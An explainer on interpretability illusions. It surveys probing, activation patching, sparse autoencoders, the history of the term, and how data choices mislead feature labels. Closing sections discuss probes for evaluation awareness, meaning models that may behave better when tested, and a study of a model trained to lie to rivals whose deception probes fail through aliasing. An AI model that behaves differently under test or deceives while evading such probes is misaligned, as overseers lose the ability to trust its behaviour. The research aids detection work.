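# Interpretability Illusions: The Ways Evidence from Inside Neural Networks Misleads Researchers

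## What counts as an interpretability illusion?

An interpretability illusion is a finding about the inside of a neural network that appears to explain what the network computes but does not match the computation. Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. The field exists because engineers write the procedure by which a network learns from examples, but not what it learns. The result is a large set of numbers. Researchers can inspect every one of them and still not know what any of them is for, so they rely on indirect methods, which can mislead.

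### Inside the network

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer that models language takes in a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should give "are" a much higher probability than "is". The model computes its prediction through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study because it is small, has twelve. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives, using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one text to the next. The numbers the network computes afresh for each text are called activations.

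At every token position the transformer keeps a running list of activations, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. This list is the residual stream. A layer adds to the stream and does not replace it. The adding happens in two stages: an attention stage, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

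h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and h″ goes on to the next layer. It follows, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, spell out, that the stream at any depth is a plain sum of the starting values and everything the earlier parts have added. That is why it makes sense to ask which part contributed what.

Each MLP in GPT-2 Small expands the 768 incoming numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 interior numbers is the activation of one neuron. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that, because of the compression, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 interior dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output, and therefore none on anything later in the network.

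Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers look at combinations of activations instead of single neurons. A list of 768 activations is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space can be used to reduce the list to a single number, by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 1) has the value 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A subspace is a flat region spanned by several directions, such as a plane. The idea that networks store concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network supposedly represents internally, usually along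 a direction or in a subspace.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model tracks grammatical number. The simplest way to start is probing. The researcher runs many sentences through the network, saves the activations at one place, labels each sentence singular or plural, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen. A linear probe also gives a direction in activation space. High accuracy shows that the information is available at that place, but not that the network uses it, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

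Activation patching changes activations inside the network and uses the resulting change in output as evidence. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

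Overwriting everything at a location is whole-state patching. A narrower version changes only the value along one direction v and leaves the rest alone:

new activation = old activation + (p_A − p_B) v,

where p_A is the value along v in the run that supplies the patch and p_B the value in the run that receives it. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) again. An old activation of (1, 0) has the value 0.6, and patching in the value 2.6 gives (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). This vector occurred in neither run, and the network may never produce it in normal use; researchers call such an activation off-distribution. Someone also has to choose v. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds it by training: the method adjusts the direction, or a larger subspace, until patching there changes the output in the way the researcher asked for.

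Dictionary learning starts without labels and without a concept in mind. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, zᵢ is the strength of the i-th dictionary entry, and λ sets the price of using entries at all. Because of that price, most entries stay at zero for any given token. The evidence is the dictionary itself, thousands or even millions of entries, each with a direction and a collection of texts on which it is most active. A person or another language model looks through those texts and writes a label such as "plural nouns". Strictly speaking the label describes a part of the SAE, and it takes a further argument to carry it over to the network.

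Visualization methods turn a network's activity into pictures. Feature visualization generates an input that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. A saliency map colours the pixels or words to which the output is most sensitive. Low-dimensional plots project activations with hundreds of dimensions onto a page, in the hope that similar ones will land near each other. A viewer has to interpret these pictures before they are evidence for any particular claim, whereas accuracies can be compared directly.

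### The claim and the evidence

An interpretability illusion requires a claim about what the network computes, evidence that seems to support the claim, and a mismatch between the claim and the computation. A result from these methods, such as a probe's score of 96 percent, is not an illusion by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines illusions in much the same way, as explanations that look valid but don't reflect the computation. This definition is broader than the one in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which used the phrase for a seemingly consistent pattern that turns out to be a mirage.

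Under this definition, the same experiment can be good evidence for one claim but create an illusion when used to support another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain this using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The question on the bottom rung is whether an activation correlates with a behaviour, on the middle rung whether changing the activation changes the behaviour, and on the top rung whether, for this particular input, a different activation would have led to a different output. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from the activations at some layer, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal. Even a successful intervention at that layer does not show that they have found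 *the* refusal mechanism.

Some disputes over whether to call a result an illusion are really disputes over what was claimed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" for certain patching results. They regard these results as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons.

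Illusions differ from random noise, which ordinary statistics can filter out. If a researcher tests 10,000 directions for a link with grammatical number and none has one, about 500 will still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. A second test on new sentences would leave about 25 of those, and a third would leave one or two. An illusion reappears when the experiment is repeated with more sentences of the same kind, and the margin of error shrinks. Replication therefore makes people more confident in a false conclusion.

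A finding can be incomplete without being an illusion. Barez and colleagues give the example of an MLP that, according to some analysis, retrieves facts about Paris. The analysis may have found a real causal path and missed others. This becomes an illusion only when someone reports the path as the whole mechanism. The distinction is not always clear, though. If one component pushes the output towards "are" and another cancels that effect, an account that mentions only the first component misrepresents what the network does, even if it describes that component accurately.

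In the examples so far, a network appears to do something it does not do. A mismatch can also hide a mechanism that is there. Researchers often test a component by ablation, removing it or overwriting it with a neutral value, to see whether the behaviour suffers. If two pathways can each do the job alone, removing either one changes nothing, and the researcher may conclude that the network does not use it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn that such redundancy can make a feature look dispensable when the network does use it. Dictionaries can also mislead in this way. A general entry for plural nouns may stay at zero on "children" because a more specialised entry has absorbed the information, and anyone watching only the general entry will think that the model missed the plural. A claim that a network does not use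 something needs as much support as a claim that it does.

### One claim and five ways to get it wrong

Consider the claim "this direction encodes whether the subject is plural". *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) defends such a claim about the language model BERT, but the direction v discussed below and the figures given for it are invented. The claim is true only if the value along v tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, and later layers use that value to choose between "is" and "are". A false claim can still look true, and it is useful to sort the ways this happens by the part of the study that introduces the error: the data, the intervention, the stand-in model, the score or the human inference. Other classifications exist, including a statistical one in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

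The first possible problem is in the data, which may not show whether v tracks the number of the subject or of the last noun before the verb. If the researcher uses only short sentences such as "The key is" and "The keys are", the subject is always the last noun before the verb, so no measurement on those sentences can separate the two properties. Separating them requires phrases whose nouns differ in number, such as "The key to the cabinets", a kind of prompt that appears in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026).

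An intervention can mislead even on varied sentences. Patching along the direction v changes "is" to "are", but v combines an inert direction, which differs between singular and plural sentences but doesn't affect later layers, with a dormant one, which could affect later layers but normally never varies. Because of the inert direction, the activation along v differs between singular and plural sentences. Patching in that difference also changes the activation along the dormant direction, which affects the output through a pathway the model doesn't use without the intervention.

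With an SAE, v may describe the stand-in model and not the original. Suppose the network stores "plural" and "subject" along two perpendicular directions and uses them separately. When both are present at strength 1, an SAE with one entry for each incurs a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single entry pointing diagonally between them incurs only about 1.41. Training therefore favours a single "plural subject" entry, with v as its direction, although the network's computation contains no such unit.

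A high score can appear to support a claim without testing it. A probe might recover whether the subject is singular or plural from the value along v with 96 percent accuracy. This would show that the information is recoverable, but not that the network uses it, as claimed. If a probe does equally well on a network with random weights, because the word "keys" leaves a trace in the activations of any network that processes it, then the 96 percent accuracy isn't evidence of anything this network learned.

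The person who reads the results can also be misled. Suppose v tracks quantity, and the ten sentences with the highest values along v all mention one, such as "a dozen keys" or "the key to both cabinets". Seven of the sentences have plural subjects and three have singular ones. A reader looking for grammar labels the direction "plural subject" and dismisses the three exceptions, although they are enough to cast doubt on the label.

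## How did the term come into use?

Researchers were warning about misleading explanations of neural networks years before anyone called them interpretability illusions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished models that people can follow step by step from "post-hoc" explanations made after a model is trained. Such an explanation may be a picture, a list of similar cases or a sentence, and it need not reveal much about how the model works. In one system Lipton describes, one network chooses actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, gives reasons for them. Those reasons sound like a player's whether or not they describe how the first network chose.

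Lipton worried that developers would tune explanations to satisfy the people who ask for them and, on purpose or by accident, produce "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

Explanations can mislead even when nobody has designed them to please people. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency methods produce pictures that depend neither on the model nor on the process that generated its data, and warned against judging such pictures by eye alone. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, came closest to the later wording. They argued that too much trust in intuition had in some cases caused "illusory progress", and that visually appealing methods can give a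 "false sense of comprehension". However, they used "illusory" to describe the field's progress and had no name for an individual finding that looks right but is wrong.

### A pattern in BERT

The earliest use of "interpretability illusion" found so far is in an April 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google. They put the phrase in quotation marks in the first sentence of the abstract but dropped the marks by the end of the introduction. They used it to describe what happened when they looked up the sentences that most strongly activate a given BERT neuron. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and to sentences about events with dates in another.

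Their paper describes the illusion in two ways that are not quite equivalent. The introduction describes patterns that are consistent within each dataset but not across datasets, while the abstract describes neurons that appear to encode a single, simple concept but actually encode something far more complex. Anyone with another dataset can check whether a pattern changes, but a change is only evidence that the neuron encodes something more complex. A pattern could also stay the same on every dataset a researcher has and still be the wrong description of the neuron.

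Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and partly to BERT, which places sentences with similar meanings close together. They attributed the rest to mistakes by the people who labelled the patterns.

### Two extensions in 2023

In the BERT study, the researchers only observed the network. Georg Lange, Aleksandar Makelov and Neel Nanda applied the term to experiments that change a network's activations, first in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong and then in a paper that November. Their illusion occurs when a patch has the intended effect through a pathway that is normally dormant.

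Makelov and colleagues start from the standard that patching a subspace should work if, and only if, the subspace faithfully represents the concept in question. In the illusion, the patch works even though the subspace does not represent the concept in the way the model's computation uses it, which violates the "only if" condition.

Wu and colleagues, in their reply, turned this into a formula for patches inside an MLP. They split the direction v into two perpendicular parts, v = v_n + v_r, where v_n is the part that the MLP's output weights cancel and v_r is the remainder. Then

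illusion effect = (result of patching along v) − (result of patching along v_r alone).

Changes along v_n cannot affect the rest of the network, so one might expect dropping v_n from the direction to make little difference. The direction counts as illusory if patching along v_r alone has much less effect than patching along v. Wu and colleagues reconstructed this formula from the test that Makelov and colleagues ran, in order to criticise it. They show that directions Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also count as illusory under it.

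Elsewhere in the same paper, Makelov and colleagues use the term much more broadly. Under the heading "Interpretability Illusions" they list Lipton's warning, the saliency tests and the BERT neurons. They also include a study by Geirhos and colleagues, who built a circuit into a model to deliberately deceive interpretability methods, and one by McGrath and colleagues, who found that patching can produce a false negative, missing a component's role because backup components take over. The formula would not capture either case. Much of the disagreement over the term comes from this difference in scope, because an objection to the narrow test does not undermine the broader category.

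Lange, Makelov and Nanda had granted early on that their label was a judgement call, since one could also say that the patch was working as intended. Wu and colleagues rejected the label. They called the general phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and the examples from real language models artifacts of the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The term survived the dispute. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues for the 2024 conference version of their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for Subspace Activation Patching*, whose abstract still refers to "interpretability illusions". Geiger was evidently willing to publish under the term, though he may not have come to agree with it.

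The other extension, to simplified models, appeared in December 2023. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) compared small transformers with simplified versions made with tools researchers often use to interpret networks. Although the phrase is in their title, they mostly write about "generalization gaps", where a simplified model matches the original closely on inputs like the training data but less closely on unfamiliar ones. Some simplified models did worse than the original on unfamiliar inputs, which would lead a researcher to underestimate the original, and one kind did slightly better.

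This changed the concept, although the name stayed the same. An illusion measured as a gap is a matter of degree, and its size depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researcher tries. The BERT and patching papers also measured things, but they used "illusion" to mean a wrong answer about what a neuron or direction represents. Friedman and colleagues ask how far a researcher can rely on a simplified model to predict what the original will do.

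### Looser and broader uses

By 2024 the phrase was familiar enough for informal use. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post from that year, applies it to averages. Suppose removing a component lowers a model's score by two points on half of the prompts and has no effect on the other half. A researcher who looks only at the average drop of one point will conclude that the component matters for the task.

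The post's author had run into this twice. One case involved a task in which a sentence names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model must supply the other, as in "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to". An SAE feature seemed important for the task as a whole, but it was active in the relevant way only when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The other case involved steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers one way. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect increased smoothly, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant fraction of the questions. The author recommended reporting the variance alongside the mean.

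This probably does not need a new name. One commenter pointed out that researchers in explainable AI had long known that methods computed on a selected dataset have this weakness. The average is also correct, and it creates an illusion only if someone takes it to describe every sentence. The same is true of averages in medicine or economics.

In the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Raphaël Millière describes illusory explanations as ones that "appear to reveal" how a network processes information but are misleading. He treats them as a serious concern about whether mechanistic interpretability is viable. He announces "a novel typology of such interpretability illusions" and possible ways to reduce their number and effects, but the abstract does not list the types.

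*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published in December 2025, uses the term most broadly. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose signals seemed to predict social emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's "dead salmons" are plausible explanations that a method produces for a network with random weights.

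The paper defines an illusion as an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect the computation. This definition goes well beyond such cases, because it covers any method and applies whether or not a random network would give the same result. The paper's survey of failures includes the reasons language models write for their own answers, which closely resemble Lipton's example of a network that had learned to sound like a human player.

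### Reader, method or network?

In all these uses, the evidence looks good until someone makes a different kind of measurement, but the papers differ on what went wrong. Leavitt and Morcos put much of the blame on researchers who trust their intuitions. Friedman and colleagues examine the simplification of the model, and Adebayo and colleagues examine the visualization method.

Long before this, psychologists had described an illusion in people's sense of their own understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises Rozenblit and Keil's "illusion of explanatory depth" as people's tendency to think they know how a bicycle or a zipper works until they are asked to explain it in detail. Chromik and colleagues found something similar with explainable AI. People felt they understood a system after reading its explanations, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.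 Messeri and Crockett (2024) write of "illusions of understanding" among scientists who use AI tools. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes their account as focused "on the researcher's side", where people come to believe they understand more of the world than they do.

An interpretability illusion differs from an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something. A student can read a correct account of a circuit and still overestimate their understanding of it. A researcher can also understand a false account well enough to explain every step and derive predictions from it. That researcher judges their own understanding accurately, but the account is still an interpretability illusion.

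Wu and colleagues' reply implies that the patching case need not involve any error, since the result only reflects the network's geometry. They are right that geometry cannot be mistaken. But a researcher may go further and conclude that the model normally stores the feature along the patched direction, and that conclusion can be false even if every number in the experiment is correct. Visual illusions are similar. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and the error is in the viewer's judgement of their length rather than in the lines themselves.

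A ruler can show that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length, but interpretability researchers only sometimes have a comparable check. Friedman and colleagues could run the original model alongside the simplified one, so it was clear that the simplified one was misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues had several datasets that suggested different meanings for the same neuron, and no reason to believe any one of them. Makelov and colleagues found that patching along one direction in an MLP had a large effect, but they trusted other evidence that the MLP contributed little to the task. Their case for an illusion therefore depends on the accuracy of earlier work on which parts of the model do the task.

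### What the word adds

The nearest alternative is "artifact", which means a result produced by the procedure itself. The term fits a saliency map that looks the same whatever the model has learned. It fits the BERT neuron less well, because that neuron did respond most strongly to questions about songs in one of the datasets, and the mistake was to generalise from that dataset. The term also covers results that nobody would take for an explanation, such as a map that is pure static.

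"False positive" comes from statistics, where it means a test result that indicates an effect when there is none. The dead salmon result is a good example, and a standard correction for multiple tests fixed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because it traces interpretability's problems to something that such corrections cannot fix. "False positive" also excludes false negatives, but Makelov and colleagues count at least one false negative among the illusions.

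"Unfaithful explanation" describes the same mismatch between an explanation and the model's computation, but leaves out whether anyone would believe the explanation. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in distinguishing faithful explanations, which accurately describe how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which make sense to a human expert. A long list of numbers may be faithful but unreadable, while a neat summary may be plausible but have nothing to do with the model's calculations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that plausible but unfaithful explanations are the dangerous ones because they are "false but convincing" and lead to unsupported confidence in AI.

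That combination is too narrow a definition of an illusion if "plausible" means easy for a human to interpret. The direction in the patching experiments is a list of 3,072 numbers that no one can interpret by looking at it. People believed in such directions because patching along them changed the model's output in the predicted way.

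## How can the choice of data change what a feature seems to mean?

Researchers often work out what a neuron responds to by looking up the inputs that activate it most, and the answer depends on which inputs they search. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched 624,712 English sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ran every sentence through BERT and saved the final layer's 768 activations at a special opening token, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most.

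The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets, even though the network was the same. On Quora they were about the meaning of songs, and in the Wikipedia passages they were about dated events. In the novels they showed characters taking things out of pockets and bags, such as a man named Pilcher pulling a walkie-talkie from a coat.

Ten sentences can have something in common by coincidence, so the researchers mixed in sets of ten drawn at random. Two people looked for a shared property in each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it was random. Both saw a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80 percent), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14 percent). In another 11 random sets, only one of them saw a pattern.

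They also tried random directions in activation space, and both people saw a pattern in 27 of 33 cases (82 percent). These directions looked as meaningful as the neurons, although there is no reason to think that BERT uses a randomly chosen direction. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, but it is unclear how many neurons that average includes. The published table divides the 25 neurons among the corpora (five, eight, six and six), so the same neuron may appear once for each corpus, which would leave far fewer than 25 different ones.

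### Why the patterns change

This happens partly because each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that used the activations to identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. In two dimensions, the points (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) are some distance apart, but both have the value 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the top Quora questions lie near the first point and the top sentences from novels near the second, they can equally activate a neuron that measures this direction and have nothing else in common.

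That explains why the pattern changes, but not why there is one. The researchers attribute it to BERT's habit of placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are then often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic. To test this, they compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of these to its nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 where people had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are small, so closeness may not fully explain the patterns.

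A few odd sentences also turned up repeatedly. On Quora, the most isolated 1 percent of questions filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left such sentences out. The last cause they give is that the people judging the sets sometimes saw patterns that weren't there.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use the geometry to distinguish global, dataset-level and local concepts. If mathematics is a global concept, sentences about mathematics become more common along one direction from any starting point. If it is a dataset-level concept, they become more common along that direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

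They looked for such directions by counting words. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group, which would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time. Within a single corpus, between 23 and 30 percent of the pairs of neurons and words showed a steady trend. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed one in all four corpora, but that is still far above chance, since four independent corpora would almost never agree by luck. So global directions do seem to exist in BERT, at least for word frequencies. But a steady trend in one corpus usually fails to appear in all the others, so a researcher with only one corpus cannot tell whether a trend is global.

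### The strong end of the range

Top-activating examples also show a neuron or feature only at its strongest, a limitation that more corpora would not remove. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) warn that many neurons that seem to have a single meaning in their top examples turn out to have several when one looks at weaker activations. The paper also describes an SAE feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training text and 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25 percent where the feature is barely active and 98 percent where its activation is above 5.

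In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations include other bridges and tourist attractions. They offer several possible reasons, including that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, that the SAE may have failed to separate related concepts, or that the label may be slightly wrong. They are not very worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

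*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* is more critical of such labels and compares them to calling water "the drowning liquid". People do drown in water, but the name leaves out nearly everything else about it.

Which side is right depends on how many weak activations there are. Suppose a feature is active at strength 10 on 20 tokens and at strength 0.5 on 980 tokens. The strong activations add up to 200 and the weak ones to 490, even though each strong activation is twenty times as large as a weak one. Bricken and colleagues weighted activations by strength for their Arabic feature and found that most of the total came from text in Arabic script, so that label is well supported. A label based only on the top examples has not been checked this way.

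They also had a person score features across the whole range of activations, divided into eleven equal intervals from zero to the maximum. This is better than reading only the top ten, but it can still give a false impression of what is typical, because the highest intervals may contain very few activations. The critic of the Claude study therefore wanted the feature browser to show what fraction of activations each interval contains.

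Images raise the same problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents images generated to activate a vision model's feature at increasing levels. The low-activation images had green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no ball, while the high-activation ones consistently had a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the top images would call it a tennis-ball feature and miss the court. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes assigning concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation rather than to the whole neuron, using the mean and spread of its activation on inputs with each concept. One range could then be labeled for courts and another for balls.

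### Inputs on which the feature stays silent

Even the full range of a feature's activations covers only inputs that activate it. For an "Arabic script" feature, these inputs can show how often the text that activates it is in Arabic script, but not how often Arabic script activates it. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their feature did not activate on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and that a different feature was active in exactly those places.

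This second quantity, called sensitivity, is harder to measure because it requires texts that fit the feature's supposed meaning, chosen without looking at whether the feature responds to them. Templeton and colleagues had no good way to produce such texts at scale. As a basic check, they tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on all of them.

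In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features on texts written by a language model. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts that activated it, asked for ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They left out any label for the feature, so a bad label could not affect the result. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

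To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the excerpts, the researchers had people compare texts with real excerpts without knowing where each text came from. The participants rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated the feature.

The 82 features are only 6 percent of the well-scored ones, so most responded reliably. But Tian and colleagues had set aside nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened. The share of unreliable features among those is unknown. Sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

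A feature that doesn't activate when the concept on its label is present may detect that concept unreliably, or it may reliably detect something narrower that researchers haven't noticed. In both cases the label is too broad. If a "harmful request" feature responds to only some harmful requests, a request that doesn't activate it may still be harmful.

### When the average hides a reversal

The choice of data matters for interventions too. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two cases in which an average effect hid prompts that did not follow it.

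Suppose an intervention raises a model's score by 1 on 80 prompts and lowers it by 3 on 20. The mean effect is

(80 × 1 − 20 × 3) / 100 = +0.2,

although the effect is negative on a fifth of the prompts. The sign of the mean depends on the mix. With 70 prompts of the first kind and 30 of the second, it would be −0.2, and a researcher would report that the same intervention on the same model does harm.

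With 100 prompts, a careful researcher might not trust the mean effect of +0.2 because the uncertainty is large. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the margin of error is about 0.03 and the mean looks firmly positive, even though no single prompt has an effect of +0.2.

Reporting the variance, as the post's author recommends, would alert readers to a problem here, since the standard deviation is 1.6, eight times the mean, but it wouldn't show them what the problem is. A bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have negative effects on about 45 percent of prompts, rather than 20 percent. A plot of the individual effects would distinguish the two cases.

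The next step would be to find what the 20 prompts have in common. In replies to comments, the author suggests measuring how much of the variance a suspected factor explains, but warns against testing one factor after another until something fits. Removing awkward prompts until the variance falls has the same problem. A researcher could look for the factor in half of the prompts and test it on the other half, though both halves would still come from the same dataset.

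### Probes that learn the wrong property

A probe trained to detect a concept can instead use any property that correlates with its labels. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such properties. Even the simplest linear probe can do this, so the problem is different from a powerful probe learning to do the task itself.

One example concerns "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from user requests, but a probe may instead learn to recognise the rigid layout, such as multiple choice, that benchmark questions tend to have.

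Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added two sets of prompts to separate layout from purpose. One set contained user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and the other contained free-form prompts from a test of dialogue reasoning. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each set as evaluation. The first probe was trained on the usual contrast and the second on all four sets.

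| Prompts | Usual contrast | All four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the layout. Length can't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets used to train that probe. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone also had almost no effect.

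It is less clear what the second probe learned. Both sets of user requests come from one collection, ShareGPT, and the test prompts come from elsewhere, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, match in style, length and topic, and differ only in the wording that suggests a test or real use. This rules out many other explanations, but the probe might still respond to a word like "benchmark" rather than to the idea of being tested.

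When two properties both predict the label, a linear probe tends to rely more on the one that varies more. Suppose the intended property shifts the activations by 1 and the other shifts them by 5. A weight of 1 on the intended property then produces the same output as a weight of 0.2 on the other. Training commonly penalises the square of each weight, so the penalty for using the intended property is 25 times larger (1 versus 0.04).

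Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive this preference and simulate a case with the same factor of five. The wrong property agreed with the label on 90 percent of the training examples, and the probe could use irrelevant dimensions to fit the other 10 percent. The probe then did badly on data where the property and label agreed 50 percent of the time. Whitening, which rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction, made the probe almost perfectly accurate as long as there were fewer irrelevant dimensions than training examples.

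Whitening cannot make a probe pick out the property the researcher meant if another property agrees with it on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies cannot distinguish the two.

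Jayabahu tested such probes on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned, through rewards, to lie to rivals every time. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. Probes trained on allies averaged 0.006 when used to detect the true bit with rivals. The true bit could still be read from the same activations, since probes trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000.

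The second group of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two properties may not account for the whole improvement. Information about the bit was present, but since the prompt contains the bit, the probes may have detected a leftover copy of it.

Testing on more allies would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were each 100 percent accurate on allies left out of their training data, but on rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

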